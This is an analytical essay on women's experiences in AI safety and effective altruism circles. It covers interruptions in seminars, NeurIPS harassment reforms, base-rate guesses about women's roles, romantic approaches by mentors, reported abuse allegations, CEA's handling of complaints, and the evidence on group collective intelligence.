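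Early studies that used software to analyse recordings disagreed on whether women were interrupted more than men. According to *What machine learning is telling us* (2023), Seré (2023) found that women received between 0.9 and 1.5 more interruptions than men, where the average was 11. Handlan and Sheng, whose summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *Gender and tone in recorded economics presentations* (2023), found similar numbers of interruptions for women and men. But they found that audience members, including women, were less likely to speak to female presenters in a positive tone. Their recordings all came from one summer conference, where the format is more structured than at a university seminar.

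The researchers then worked together on *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Handlan and colleagues, 2026), which combined human ratings with audio analysis across thousands of talks. Within the same seminar series, audiences interrupted women more than men, even after allowing for the presenter, the paper and the audience. More of the interruptions women faced were negative or cut them off mid-sentence, which is the best answer to Simonsohn, because few speakers would welcome someone talking over them. Women in the audience also engaged more with female presenters, so some of the extra attention was probably friendly.

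Rules about when to ask questions may not help much. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), only 8% of the seminars in the original study had such rules. At the summer conference, where they were more common, Dupas and colleagues found little evidence that the rules reduced the differences. But they compared sessions that already had different rules, and the sessions with the most aggressive audiences may have been the ones that adopted rules.

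Women may be cautious partly because they are treated badly. In an American Economic Association survey cited by Dupas and colleagues, 46% of women and 18% of men said they had stayed silent at a conference or seminar to avoid harassment, discrimination or disrespect. Economists are known for aggressive seminars, so these figures probably don't apply well to fields with a gentler style. But in a smaller study of job talks in five engineering departments, women also received more questions and follow-ups than men, and those audiences may be more like the ones in technical AI safety.

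Many AI safety events rely on short talks, workshops and one-to-ones, where nobody counts interruptions. A similar difference in treatment would be harder to see there, and it could matter more because a newcomer may have only 20 minutes with the person whose advice she came for.

### Complaints and changes at NeurIPS

The Neural Information Processing Systems conference, now called NeurIPS, is one of the main meetings for AI researchers, including many who work on safety. Kahn (2019), in *Sexual Harassment Issues Highlighted at a Leading A.I. Conference*, reports that at the 2017 meeting in Long Beach, California, a well-known researcher publicly joked about sexual assault. Two other prominent researchers were then accused of sexual misconduct. Google suspended and eventually fired one, and the other resigned from a university post.

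The organisers then surveyed attendees about their experiences. Many reported sexual harassment, and many thought the conference permitted a sexist atmosphere. In 2018 the organisers introduced a conduct policy for all participants and changed the official acronym from NIPS, which had lent itself to juvenile and sexist jokes, to NeurIPS.

Many women at the 2018 conference said that the atmosphere had become more welcoming. Kahn plausibly credits the changes, but they were all made at the same time and at the height of the #MeToo movement, when harassment was widely discussed. Women who had found the earlier meetings intolerable may also have stayed away in 2018. Kahn gives no percentages for either the survey or the later reports, so we can't tell how large the improvement was.

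Harassment came up again at the conference in 2019, in a keynote talk on human cognition by the psychologist Celeste Kidd. Kidd had left the University of Rochester after she and eight others accused it of mishandling their complaints about a professor. At the end of the talk, she told men who had become afraid to mentor women that they had been misled, because women rarely make accusations over an innocent mistake. The audience gave her a standing ovation.

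The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, asked about a problem, acted on the answers and heard from women that things had improved. Smaller workshops could easily copy the survey and the conduct policy. But a conduct policy is better suited to harassment than to honest mistakes. A man who asks a female researcher whose guest she is has probably broken no rule, and she is unlikely to file a complaint.

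## Why do occasional wrong guesses become a regular experience, and what is wrong with them?

A female researcher may be asked whose guest she is at most of the events she attends, even if each man who asks does so only once in his life. She meets many people at each event, and only one of them has to guess wrong. It is harder to say whether the guess wrongs her, particularly if it fits who usually comes. Some philosophers think the belief itself can wrong her, while others blame only a careless inference or what the man says and does.

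### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 60 people come to an evening event at an AI safety workshop. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Researchers | Staff | Partners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 46 | 2 | 0 | 48 |
| Women | 7 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The base rate of researchers, meaning their share of a group, is 96% among the men here and 58% among the women. Someone who knows only a person's gender therefore has reason to be less sure that a woman is a researcher than that a man is. But "researcher" is still the best guess about a woman, and a guess that she is someone's partner is wrong three times in four.

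Only three of the 12 women at the event are partners. The guess may seem more accurate than that because all the partners are women, which is easy to confuse with most of the women being partners.

Suppose that one person in ten makes this guess aloud on meeting a woman, and that a female researcher meets 20 people at an event. If their guesses are independent, the probability that nobody makes it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so she has an 88% chance of hearing it at least once. On average, she hears it twice. Most of the people she meets have done nothing wrong, and they may find it hard to believe that this happens to her at almost every event.

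Moderate improvements in behaviour would not help her much. If half of the people who make the guess stopped, she would still have a 64% chance of hearing it that evening. The chance would fall below 10% only if no more than about one person in 200 made it. However, the guesses are not fully independent. A friend who introduces her as a researcher may prevent several mistakes at once, and regular attendees learn who she is. The risk is therefore probably highest for newcomers, who have the most to gain from being taken seriously.

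### The Petrie multiplier

Karen Petrie, a computer scientist at Dundee University, described another way that being in a minority can multiply bad experiences. Gent (2013) named the effect after her in *The Petrie Multiplier*. Suppose that 90 men and 10 women each make one sexist remark to a random person of the other sex. The women receive an average of nine remarks each, and the men receive an average of about 0.11. The average woman hears 81 times as many remarks as the average man, and at least 80 of the men hear none.

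If *m* men and *w* women each make *k* remarks to the other sex, a woman receives *km*/*w* on average and a man *kw*/*m*, so a woman receives (*m*/*w*)² times as many as a man. The ratio is squared because more people make remarks to women and fewer women share them. In Gent's example, 40 men and 10 women exchange 70 remarks at random. The woman who receives the fewest gets four, and the man who receives the most gets three.

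The men in these examples behave no worse than the women, which was Petrie's point. "This isn't anti-men," she told The Courier (*Sexism in tech jobs explained by Dundee University lecturer*). The multiplier also shows how men and women at the same event could honestly disagree about how much sexism there was. If everyone behaved the same way but the group had 20 women and 80 men, each woman would hear four remarks instead of nine.

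The squared ratio depends on everyone making a fixed number of remarks, however few people of the other sex they meet. Chart (2013), in a post also called *The Petrie Multiplier*, objected that sexists would then have to go looking for women. Gent reports that Chart's simulation without the fixed number gave similar results.

One of Gent's readers, however, calculated a much smaller effect. Suppose that whenever a man and a woman meet, each is equally likely to make a remark to the other. The women as a group then receive as many remarks as the men, but with ten women and 90 men, the average woman hears nine times as many as the average man, not 81 times. Gent accepted the calculation and said it "depends" which model is closer to reality. The reader's model suits wrong guesses better, since people mistake women for partners when they happen to meet them, not by seeking them out.

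Both models also assume that people make remarks only to the other sex, but a woman can also mistake another woman for someone's partner. If anyone can make this guess, how often a woman hears it depends on how many people she meets and how likely each of them is to make it. The proportion of women at the event then matters only indirectly, by shaping what people expect a researcher to look like.

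Evidence from hospitals suggests that expectations matter a lot. About half of the residents in the survey by de Bourmont and colleagues were women, so the multiplier predicts no gap between the sexes, but the survey found a large one. The multiplier is a better model of sexist remarks than of mistakes about people's roles.

### John Hope Franklin at the Cosmos Club

In the invented example, the guess that a woman is a partner was a bad one from the start. The ethical question is harder when a guess is likely to be right. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) discusses an incident from 1995. The night before the historian John Hope Franklin received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat.

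Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black, so the woman doesn't seem to have ignored the base rates. Ignoring them is a mistake too, as Gendler illustrates with an example from a CIA handbook. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. Of every 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian, so only 41% of such reports would be right.

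The difficulty is that three plausible claims about the woman at the club can't all be true:

1. Her evidence supported her belief that Franklin was an attendant.
2. Believing what the evidence supports wrongs nobody.
3. Her belief wronged Franklin, quite apart from the order to fetch her coat.

Marušić and White (2018) explain in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* why the puzzle is hard to resolve. Moral considerations don't bear on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for or against holding it. But if the evidence already counts against the belief, moral considerations seem unnecessary.

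Franklin's case is a poor example of a well-supported guess. He pointed out to the woman that all the attendants were in uniform, and he was wearing a suit. Suppose 38 of the 40 black men in the building were attendants, all in uniform. A black man in a suit then had to be one of the other two. The woman used the base rate for black men at the club and missed the better evidence of his clothes. Someone who takes a woman for someone's partner while she is explaining her experiment makes the same mistake.

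Gendler is more pessimistic about such cases. She argues that people who reject a society's racial categories must either fail to absorb some accurate information about that society or spend mental effort controlling the associations that the information creates. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people can avoid both problems by arranging their surroundings so that the associations do not come to mind. Workshop organisers might do this by sending everyone a list of participants' projects beforehand, though the paper does not test that idea.

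### The argument that beliefs can wrong

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, she imagines a dinner after a philosophy conference. One diner, Jim, mistakes a fellow philosopher for a waiter and asks him for his water, because the philosopher's skin colour is closer to the waiters' than to the other diners'. Jim could apologise by explaining that his evidence pointed to a waiter and that he meant no harm. Basu thinks the philosopher would be just as resentful after this apology, and that the resentment is a sign of a real wrong.

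Basu then argues by elimination in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*. The wrong cannot lie only in what people do, because a security guard who believes that a customer stole the handbag she is carrying, but dislikes his employer too much to stop her, still seems to wrong her. Nor can it lie only in ill will or bad reasoning, because an unjust society can produce good evidence for objectionable beliefs. A waiter who has read that black diners tip less on average might expect a small tip from a black customer without hating anyone or misreading the research.

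In Basu's view, the belief itself is a wrong, because we owe it to other people to relate to them as people and not as objects whose behaviour we predict. A person's profession is often central to how she sees herself, and Jim replaced the philosopher's own description with a statistic. His apology makes this worse by explaining how he reached his belief. Mistaking a white man at a Beyoncé concert for a member of staff is also a wrong, but a smaller one, because members of marginalised groups depend more on other people's recognition.

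A woman can object to being mistaken for a waiter or somebody's partner without thinking there is anything shameful about being either. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief can wrong someone without being negative, or even false.

*Radical moral encroachment* (Basu, 2019) allows for such wrongs by requiring stronger evidence for a belief when the moral stakes are higher. On this view, nine-to-one odds might justify believing that a stranger on a train is a commuter, but not that a woman at a law firm is a secretary.

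The weak point of Basu's argument is its appeal to intuition. Basu asks readers to grant from the start that the waiter's belief seems to wrong the customer. Someone who thinks a private expectation about a tip wrongs nobody has no need to look for a wrong in the waiter's actions, his reasoning or anywhere else.

### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists hold that only evidence and considerations of truth determine whether a belief is justified. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner considers someone who concludes that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most women there are. Gardiner thinks any moral mistake in such a belief comes from a mistake about the evidence, so moral stakes need not change how much evidence is enough to justify it.

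The most detailed account of the mistake comes from Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. They imagine a party where almost all the guests are white and almost all the catering staff are not. A guest reasons in four steps:

1. Almost all the guests are white, and almost all the staff are not.
2. A non-white person picked arbitrarily is unlikely to be a guest.
3. This non-white person is unlikely to be a guest.
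4. This person is not a guest.

Enoch and Spectre accept the facts about the group. But to apply them to this person, the guest needs a reason to think the person is typical of the group, and having noticed nothing unusual isn't enough. Even if the person is unlikely to be a guest, it doesn't follow that they aren't one, just as the owner of a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will.

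The demand for typicality seems too strict. The calculation about the fighter applies a base rate to one aircraft, and nobody thinks the pilot needs proof that the aircraft is typical. When people know nothing else, a base rate is often the best guide. But at a party they nearly always know something else, such as what a woman is talking about or what her badge says, and they can ask her if they want to know more. Careless inference therefore explains most real cases, but not those in which the evidence still favours the wrong answer after someone has considered it fairly.

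Enoch and Spectre also have a strong objection to raising the standard of evidence. A man might be 80% confident that a woman is an assistant without believing it. She would presumably be almost as annoyed, but a stricter standard for belief would not lower his confidence. If he had a moral duty to lower that too, he would have to think, "The evidence makes this likely, but for moral reasons I won't consider it likely." It is doubtful that anyone can sincerely think this.

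In *How (Not) To Wrong Others with Our Thoughts*, Bratu (2022) argues for a compromise in which stereotyping someone in thought can harm them without wronging them. In her example, Anna sees a young woman setting up a laptop before a keynote lecture and concludes that she must be conference staff. The woman is the speaker, but Anna hides her surprise. For Bratu, Anna has violated no duty, because people are free to think what they like. She has still harmed the speaker, who does not want others to think of her in stereotypes. Ending a relationship can likewise hurt someone without wronging them. Bratu admits that this verdict is weaker than many people want, since it gives the speaker no claim to an apology.

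Bratu's view seems the most plausible for a guess that stays private, but women mostly report guesses that they heard. All these philosophers can agree that saying such a guess aloud may wrong someone. Repetition gives people a further reason for care. Basu quotes the philosopher Tommie Shelby's argument that lesser racial wrongs can add up to a heavy burden even when the people responsible are not "moral monsters". A man who asks a researcher whose wife she is can foresee that others may already have made such guesses about her.

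### Asking what someone works on

An open question such as "What do you work on?" is a good choice on all of these views. For Basu, it lets the woman describe herself. For Enoch and Spectre, the asker may owe it to her to gather evidence before reaching a conclusion, and the question is a way to do that. It doesn't remove the associations that worry Gendler, but it lets the asker learn what the woman does without relying on them.

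The views differ about a man who politely asks the question after privately deciding that she is someone's partner. Basu would say that he has already wronged her. Enoch and Spectre would say that his belief may be unjustified but does not in itself wrong her, and Bratu would say that it may harm her. She will probably never know what he believed, so this disagreement makes little difference to how people should behave at a workshop.

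Asking a woman what she does also works if she is there as someone's partner, because a partner who teaches chemistry can answer as easily as a researcher. But asking this selectively can still reveal a guess. A man who asks women what they do, but asks men about the latest interpretability paper, has guessed that the men are the researchers.

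## What happens when professional contact turns into a romantic approach?

A woman who asks a senior researcher for help can lose a mentor if he asks her on a date instead, even if he is polite and accepts her refusal. Women in and around AI safety have also described harassment, retaliation and sexual assault. There are no good figures for how common any of this is, partly because people seldom report the milder incidents.

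### Lost mentors and doubtful invitations

The researcher with five years in the field who commented on the announcement of Athena wrote that most of the approaches she received were respectful, and became a problem only because they were so regular. She said that senior researchers whose mentoring she had sought avoided her after she turned them down, and that this had serious consequences for her career.

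A few approaches are enough to have that effect. Suppose six senior researchers work on a newcomer's topic, and two of them ask her out and then keep their distance. Each has asked out only one person, once. She has lost a third of her possible mentors and the references they might have written, while a man with the same interests probably still has all six. The shortage of women makes this worse because a few women receive most of the approaches, much as in the Petrie multiplier.

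The two researchers may keep away because they are embarrassed or because they think she would prefer it. Either way, she loses their help. A man who keeps answering her questions about the project does her much less harm than one who avoids her out of tact.

An approach by a mentor is riskier for a woman than one by a peer, since the mentor may later write her reference or sit on a hiring panel. But peers can also cause harm. *On sexism in the effective altruism community* mentions a friend and co-worker who asked the writer out at a work retreat, and later said rude things about her and told other co-workers details of her private life.

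Romantic approaches also make it harder to tell whether an invitation is professional. One commenter on *EA sexual harassment* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, reported unwelcome flirting at more than half of about ten effective altruism conferences. The flirting included messages in the conference app, one-to-one meetings in which the other person seemed interested only in personal matters, and questions such as "what's your type?" The commenter could not recall anything similar at about 20 other professional conferences.

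After a few professional meetings have turned into romantic approaches, a woman has reason to question the motives of the next man who asks to meet, even if he only wants to discuss her paper. She may turn down some useful meetings. She may also start to doubt that earlier encouragement from men was sincere.

### Should events be free of dating?

EA Global, the movement's main conference series, asks attendees not to use its app for dating. Its code of conduct, which the organisers revised in January 2026 (*Minor updates to the EA Global code of conduct*), describes the conference as a professional event for learning and networking. Anyone whose behaviour causes a problem must stop immediately when asked. The organisers may act against people who break the code or repeatedly make others uncomfortable.

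Effective altruists have argued on their forum about how far such rules should go. Those who want one-to-ones kept strictly professional point out that conference time is scarce, so a meeting booked because of attraction may take the place of a useful one. The person who receives the request can't opt out of it. An undergraduate at her first conference who gets several such requests may start to doubt the motives of the researchers she most wants to meet.

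Others worry about losing relationships between people who care about the same problems. Motives are also often mixed. A man may want to meet a woman both because he likes her research and because he finds her attractive, and a strict rule could leave him unsure whether he may write to her at all. One participant had decided never to ask anyone in the community out because finding an acceptable way to do it took too much effort.

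The same participant had once suggested that people looking for a partner say so on their conference profiles, so that interested attendees could contact them elsewhere. Some people disliked the idea because it made them wonder whether their own one-to-one meetings had a hidden purpose.

The stricter side has the better argument about one-to-ones. Someone looking for a partner can go to a party or a speed-dating evening, but a newcomer who needs advice from a particular researcher may have no other chance to get it. Another participant suggested asking yourself whether you would make the same request of an otherwise identical person you didn't find attractive, which is a fairly good test for mixed motives.

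Strict rules are harder to defend at parties. The code covers social events related to the conference, and one critic noted that an earlier version listed "unwanted sexual attention" among the things that don't belong there. Taken literally, that would forbid a woman from asking a man out at an after-party, even if she accepted his refusal at once. The commenter who had encountered so much flirting at conferences thought it could be appropriate at an after-party, as long as the other person wasn't rebuffing it.

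Separating work from parties solves only part of the problem, though. Quadratic Reciprocity observed that people in Berkeley make important professional decisions at parties. A mentor whom a woman turns down at a party may also still avoid her at work.

### Allegations of harassment and assault

In February 2023, seven women connected to effective altruism told TIME that they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault in the community. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people. It checked the women's accounts with others involved and people the women had confided in, and against documents from the time. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area.

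Several allegations concern men with influence over careers. One woman said that a man who steered promising students towards sought-after jobs had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She found that he expected her to stay at his home, and he made a sexual remark when she arrived. Another said that when she was an undergraduate, a speaker at an affiliated conference invited her to dinner after she answered his mathematics questions correctly. He soon suggested that she join his polyamorous relationship.

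TIME also describes a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. Two women accused one of the people who ran it of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The residents used a shared document to discuss what to do. One resident estimated there that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was 27% to 96%.

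The arithmetic is right for about 31 people, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 96%. But these are the chances that at least one of 31 randomly chosen people has committed an assault. The residents needed to judge what one man had done, given what two women had said about him. Like the woman who handed John Hope Franklin her coat check, the resident relied on a base rate and left out the evidence about the individual.

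Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs EA Global, acknowledged to TIME that sexual harassment had occurred. But she questioned whether the movement was responsible, arguing that every social group has this problem and that some of the accused had little to do with effective altruism beyond attending an event years earlier. She had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations.

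The women partly blamed the movement, citing its male majority, its polyamorous subculture and its mixture of work and private life. They also said that members could use their sense of doing good to excuse how they treated the people around them. Whether a man counts as an effective altruist makes little difference to a student whose job interview depends on his goodwill, but it does affect what CEA can do. CEA can ban him from its conferences but has no power over what happens in a private house.

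In March 2023, Bloomberg reported on abuse in rationalist communities, which overlap with AI safety in the Bay Area. Some women may have spoken to both outlets, so the accounts in the two reports can't simply be added together.

### Lucretia's account

Lucretia gives a much longer first-hand account in *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine* (2023). As the title indicates, she was one of the seven women, so her account adds detail to the magazine's report but does not independently confirm it.

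Lucretia writes that as an undergraduate she met an AI safety researcher who followed manuals that teach men to override women's refusals. She says that he used effective altruism conferences and their after-parties to find women to use these methods on, and that he abused her, including sexually. After graduating, she drove to the Bay Area to get into machine learning. Thieves took her luggage on the way, and she arrived with less than $500. He was one of the few people she knew there, so she stayed at his house.

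Lucretia later reported him to the residents of a large shared house he ran, because young women lived there. She says he responded by telling influential AI researchers that she was vindictive and had mental health problems. He also paid an unqualified man to investigate, and the man declared him innocent. A woman who helped run the house took Lucretia's side, and Lucretia says that residents then attacked the woman's reputation and put financial pressure on her. The woman lost tens of thousands of dollars and stopped raising money for her company.

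Lucretia left AI safety completely. She had panic attacks and became afraid of conferences and networking events in the Bay Area. She also came to associate the field with the man, because his wish to control women reminded her of the field's aim of controlling advanced AI. It took her years to separate the two and return.

This is one person's testimony, and Lucretia is not sure that her experience is representative. She doesn't name the man, for fear of more retaliation, so readers can't check most of the details or hear his side. Her claim that sexual violence is systemic in Silicon Valley is harder to assess, because it rests partly on what other women told her. But she is the best witness to how the experience affected her own work. If her account is accurate, she stayed away from many events because of one man, who may not have attended them.

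### Who causes the harm, and how people respond

*On sexism in the effective altruism community* argues that a handful of people cause most of the problems. Lucretia's account fits this claim better than the Athena commenter's does, because Lucretia describes prolonged abuse by one man, while the Athena commenter describes approaches by many. Both patterns could be common. Excluding a few people might prevent much of the worst misconduct, but it would do little to reduce a steady series of polite requests for dates from many different people.

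The essay also suggests that complaints meet defensiveness because many men in the movement have suffered from exclusion, and either want to protect others from it or fear that it will happen to them again. Its example is a student who tweeted that a man had hit on her at an effective altruism meetup. She had not called it harassment or asked for a ban on flirting. Some people sympathised, but many others asked whether flirting was now forbidden or how to define it, and someone polled other women for their views.

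The writer's theory about men's motives is hard to test, but her example shows how a debate about norms can keep one person's complaint from being heard. She tells women they can say they disliked something without first working out what rules everyone should follow.

More serious complaints have drawn similar reactions. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan told TIME that men at informal gatherings had pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous relationships. After a separate incident of harassment, she wrote on the movement's forum in 2022 that its culture was hostile to women. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and she eventually removed it.

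### Reporting to the community health team

CEA's community health team takes reports, including anonymous ones, about people throughout the movement. A commenter on *EA sexual harassment* says the team has had the equivalent of five to seven full-time staff for years and that its contact form requires only a few words. The team encourages people to report small concerns, because several together may reveal a pattern.

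Catherine (2023), a member of the team, wrote in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* that the team does not want someone at CEA's events, however valuable their work, if it has good reason to think they have committed a serious offence such as assault. It had made about five exceptions in thousands of conference applications over seven years. In some of these cases, the victim had asked the team not to act, for example because they feared it would put them in more danger.

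The team is more lenient about minor cases, such as flirting that makes someone uncomfortable between people with no significant difference in power. It may recommend turning down an applicant whose admission was already in doubt. If the organisers see a lot of value in having the applicant there, the team looks for other ways to reduce the risk, such as explaining to the applicant how their behaviour came across.

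Several readers had asked whether the team goes easier on people whose work it values. Catherine's answer amounts to no for serious offences and partly yes for minor ones. One reader argued that women would be less willing to report someone if they expected the team to compare his contribution to the movement with theirs. Another pointed out that outsiders mostly have to rely on the team's own account of how it handles cases.

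Some of this secrecy is deliberate. In a 2022 post quoted by TIME, Wise argued that private restrictions protect the community if a concern is accurate and spare the accused person's reputation if it isn't. But secrecy also means a woman may accept a mentor without knowing that others have complained about him.

The team can also deal more easily with one man who approaches many women than with several men who approach the same woman. If five women report the same man, the team can see a pattern and act. But if five senior researchers each politely ask the same woman out, none of them has done anything that would justify a ban, even if she has lost five mentors.

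Some people have had good experiences with reporting. *On sexism in the effective altruism community* expresses trust in the team and recommends it, but says that some people don't feel comfortable going to it and leave the community instead. A commenter on *EA sexual harassment* who works in Washington reported an incident at an AI policy event and got much more help from the organisers than they would have expected in industry. At another event, CEA's staff objected to a vendor's behaviour that the commenter had not thought of reporting.

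CEA handled a case among its own staff much less well. In early 2026 a former employee published an account of sexual harassment there, which two independent investigations had supported. CEA's chief executive publicly apologised and acknowledged serious mistakes. The case concerned CEA as an employer, so it is weak evidence about how the community health team treats reports from conferences. Still, women might reasonably be less willing to confide in a team in the same organisation.

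### How common is it?

Nobody appears to have published a survey between 2024 and 2026 that measures how often women at these events receive unwanted approaches. The community health team began a project on women's experiences in December 2022, for which Catherine planned to use conference feedback forms, the movement's surveys and the team's own records. *EA sexual harassment* reports that the project also included about 40 interviews, but could not find any published results.

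That post's own estimate uses older figures. The community health team handled 19 cases of harm between people in 2021, and the author judged that three to six clearly involved sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is an annual rate of 0.03% to 0.13%. The equivalent offices at Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive reports at a rate of about 0.6% to 2% a year and open formal investigations at 0.09% to 0.17%. The author was therefore not convinced that effective altruism is unusually bad.

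The comparison is weak, as many commenters pointed out. It counts only reported cases, and students may be more willing to report to a well-known university office than members of a scattered movement are to report to CEA. It also leaves out complaints made to employers. If nearly all the complaints come from women, the rate per woman is the fairer measure. Women are little more than a quarter of effective altruists but about half of students, so using that measure would nearly double the movement's rate relative to a university's. The movement's rate would still be lower, but under-reporting could account for the remaining gap.

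The commenter who described flirting at more than half of about ten conferences had reported none of it. Each instance seemed minor, reporting seemed more trouble than it was worth, and the commenter wanted to stay on good terms with some of the people involved. But the main reason was that the commenter was unsure whether the behaviour broke any rule, since the community mixes social and professional life and most of the people responsible were better established in it. Most of these incidents were probably milder than the cases the author counted, but they show how much can go unrecorded in the official figures.

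More reports can even be a sign of improvement. Durham University, where the post's author studied, ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported sexual assaults in the years after it made reporting easier.

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. In a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, which the post also cites, 18% of women who identified as effective altruists said they had been sexually harassed at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20% of other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. The differences are small, and lifetime figures include the years before a woman joined the movement, so they are weak evidence about harassment at its events.

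Women with experience of both effective altruism and other communities disagree about how the two compare. One guessed that the movement was better than average, basing this mainly on the sexual harassment she had dealt with both inside and outside it. Another commenter suggested that harassment might be more common in AI circles or in the Bay Area than elsewhere in the movement, and Lucretia's experience of two cities is consistent with this. If the suggestion is right, an accurate average for effective altruism would still be a poor guide to what a woman can expect at an AI safety event in Berkeley.

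## What is the case for having more women in the field, and have programmes helped?

Fairness and the need for able people are good reasons to want more women in AI safety and existential-risk research. The claim that groups with more women do better research has much weaker support. Several programmes now train women or introduce them to one another, but none appears to have published evidence that it brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out. A randomised trial in economics suggests that mentoring can help women who already have a first job.

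### Fairness

Women are entitled to the same chances as men even if their absence doesn't harm the field. A woman who loses a mentor because she wouldn't go on a date with him has a legitimate complaint, regardless of the quality of her research.

This argument concerns how people treat women, so it doesn't imply that women should make up any particular share of the field. If a third of the people who have the right training and want the work are women, a field can be one-third women even if its members have treated all of them fairly. Schools and universities may have discouraged other women years earlier, but a fellowship can do little about that.

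Programmes that exclude men are more contentious. In the discussion of Athena, a mentorship programme in technical AI safety for women and people of other marginalised genders, one critic called such efforts "demographic favouritism". A man from an obscure university who knows nobody in the field can't apply, though he might gain as much from a mentor as a woman would. Excluding men is easiest to defend where the obstacle mostly affects women, as mentors' romantic approaches seem to, and harder to defend as a remedy for a lack of contacts. Many of the changes that Beard and Levy recommended for existential-risk research, such as those to funding and leadership, could help outsiders of either sex.

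### A field that needs able people

A reader named Lewis suggested a simpler case for Athena: "we need everyone we can get". If many able people feel unwelcome because of their gender, the field loses their work, which is a problem even for someone who does not value diversity. Some readers who doubted that diverse teams have better ideas accepted this argument.

If enough additional women applied to MATS to match the number of men, and they were as able as the current women applicants, roughly 38% more applicants would meet the mentors' standard. Women were 31% of the 2026 applicants who gave their gender, so equal numbers would require another 38 women for every 100 of these applicants. The estimate relies on women and men having met the standard at about the same rate.

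If the number of places stayed the same, MATS could be more selective, taking, for example, the top 5.8% of applicants instead of the top 8%. If ability follows a bell curve and MATS always picks the best people, the average fellow would be about 0.14 standard deviations more able. That is a modest gain, like moving from the 50th percentile of a group to the 56th. The larger pool would matter more if progress depends on a few exceptional people, because it would contain about 14 of them instead of ten.

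However, AI safety can't get all of this gain by being more welcoming, because many of the missing women never trained for such work. Even by the broadest count, women are 34% of American AI professionals. If they made up that share of MATS applicants, about 36 women would apply for every 69 men, and the pool would grow by 5%. The field itself may therefore put off fairly few able women at this stage, at least in technical work. Governance may have more to gain because it can recruit from disciplines with more women.

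The field loses more when a woman leaves after five years as a researcher than when she leaves at the start, because other people have spent time training her and a newcomer can't quickly replace her. MATS also turns away about 95% of its applicants, so attracting more beginners won't produce more researchers unless the number of places grows. The talent argument is therefore a better reason to keep the women already in the field than to hold more introductory events.

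### Are groups with more women more intelligent?

A 2016 HuffPost essay made the bolder argument that, fairness aside, existential-risk research needs women because groups with more women are more intelligent. It called the shortage of women "an existential emergency". Its evidence for the shortage was thin. It cites a random sample of 40 members of a Facebook group on existential risk, of whom three were women, but many members of such a group presumably do no research.

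The claim about intelligence comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), which reports experiments on 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first experiment, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. Woolley and colleagues so gave each group a single score, *c*, for collective intelligence. Groups with a higher *c* also did better at draughts against a computer at the end of the session. A second experiment, with 152 groups, gave similar results.

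Woolley and colleagues then looked for things that went with a high *c*:

| Property of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Average intelligence of the members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.23 means that the share of women accounts for about 5% of the variation in *c* (0.23²). People were assigned to groups at random, so the result can't be due to able groups attracting more women. But the effect is small, and the essay overstated it. The essay correctly said that there was no strong link between a group's intelligence and that of its cleverest member, where the correlation was 0.19, so it was inconsistent to treat 0.23 as an emergency.

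Woolley and colleagues concluded that groups with more women did better largely because the women in the experiments were better than the men at reading emotions. The evidence for that explanation was borderline. They reported a p-value of 0.03, which corresponds to a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test gives 0.054.

If the explanation is right, a team should look for social skill rather than for women as such. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people with social skills are good for a group whether they are men or women. Hiring more women would raise a team's *c* only if the women available were more socially skilled than the men. That may not be true in AI safety, because neither its women nor its men are a random sample of the population. The finding is also an odd argument for diversity because, as MIT News pointed out, it implies that *c* should keep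 rising with the share of women, so the best group would have no men.

### Later tests of collective intelligence

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing *c* itself. Of the 19 samples collected by late 2019, only seven came from teams without Woolley or her co-authors. Those teams' attempts all failed at least in part, while every attempt involving Woolley or her co-authors succeeded. The independent teams may have used different tasks or made mistakes, but the difference is a reason for caution.

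Barlow's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* describes one of the failures, a study of groups that worked together online. *Smart groups of smart people* reports another challenge, from three experiments with 312 people in which members' IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. A separate group intelligence would have had little left to explain.

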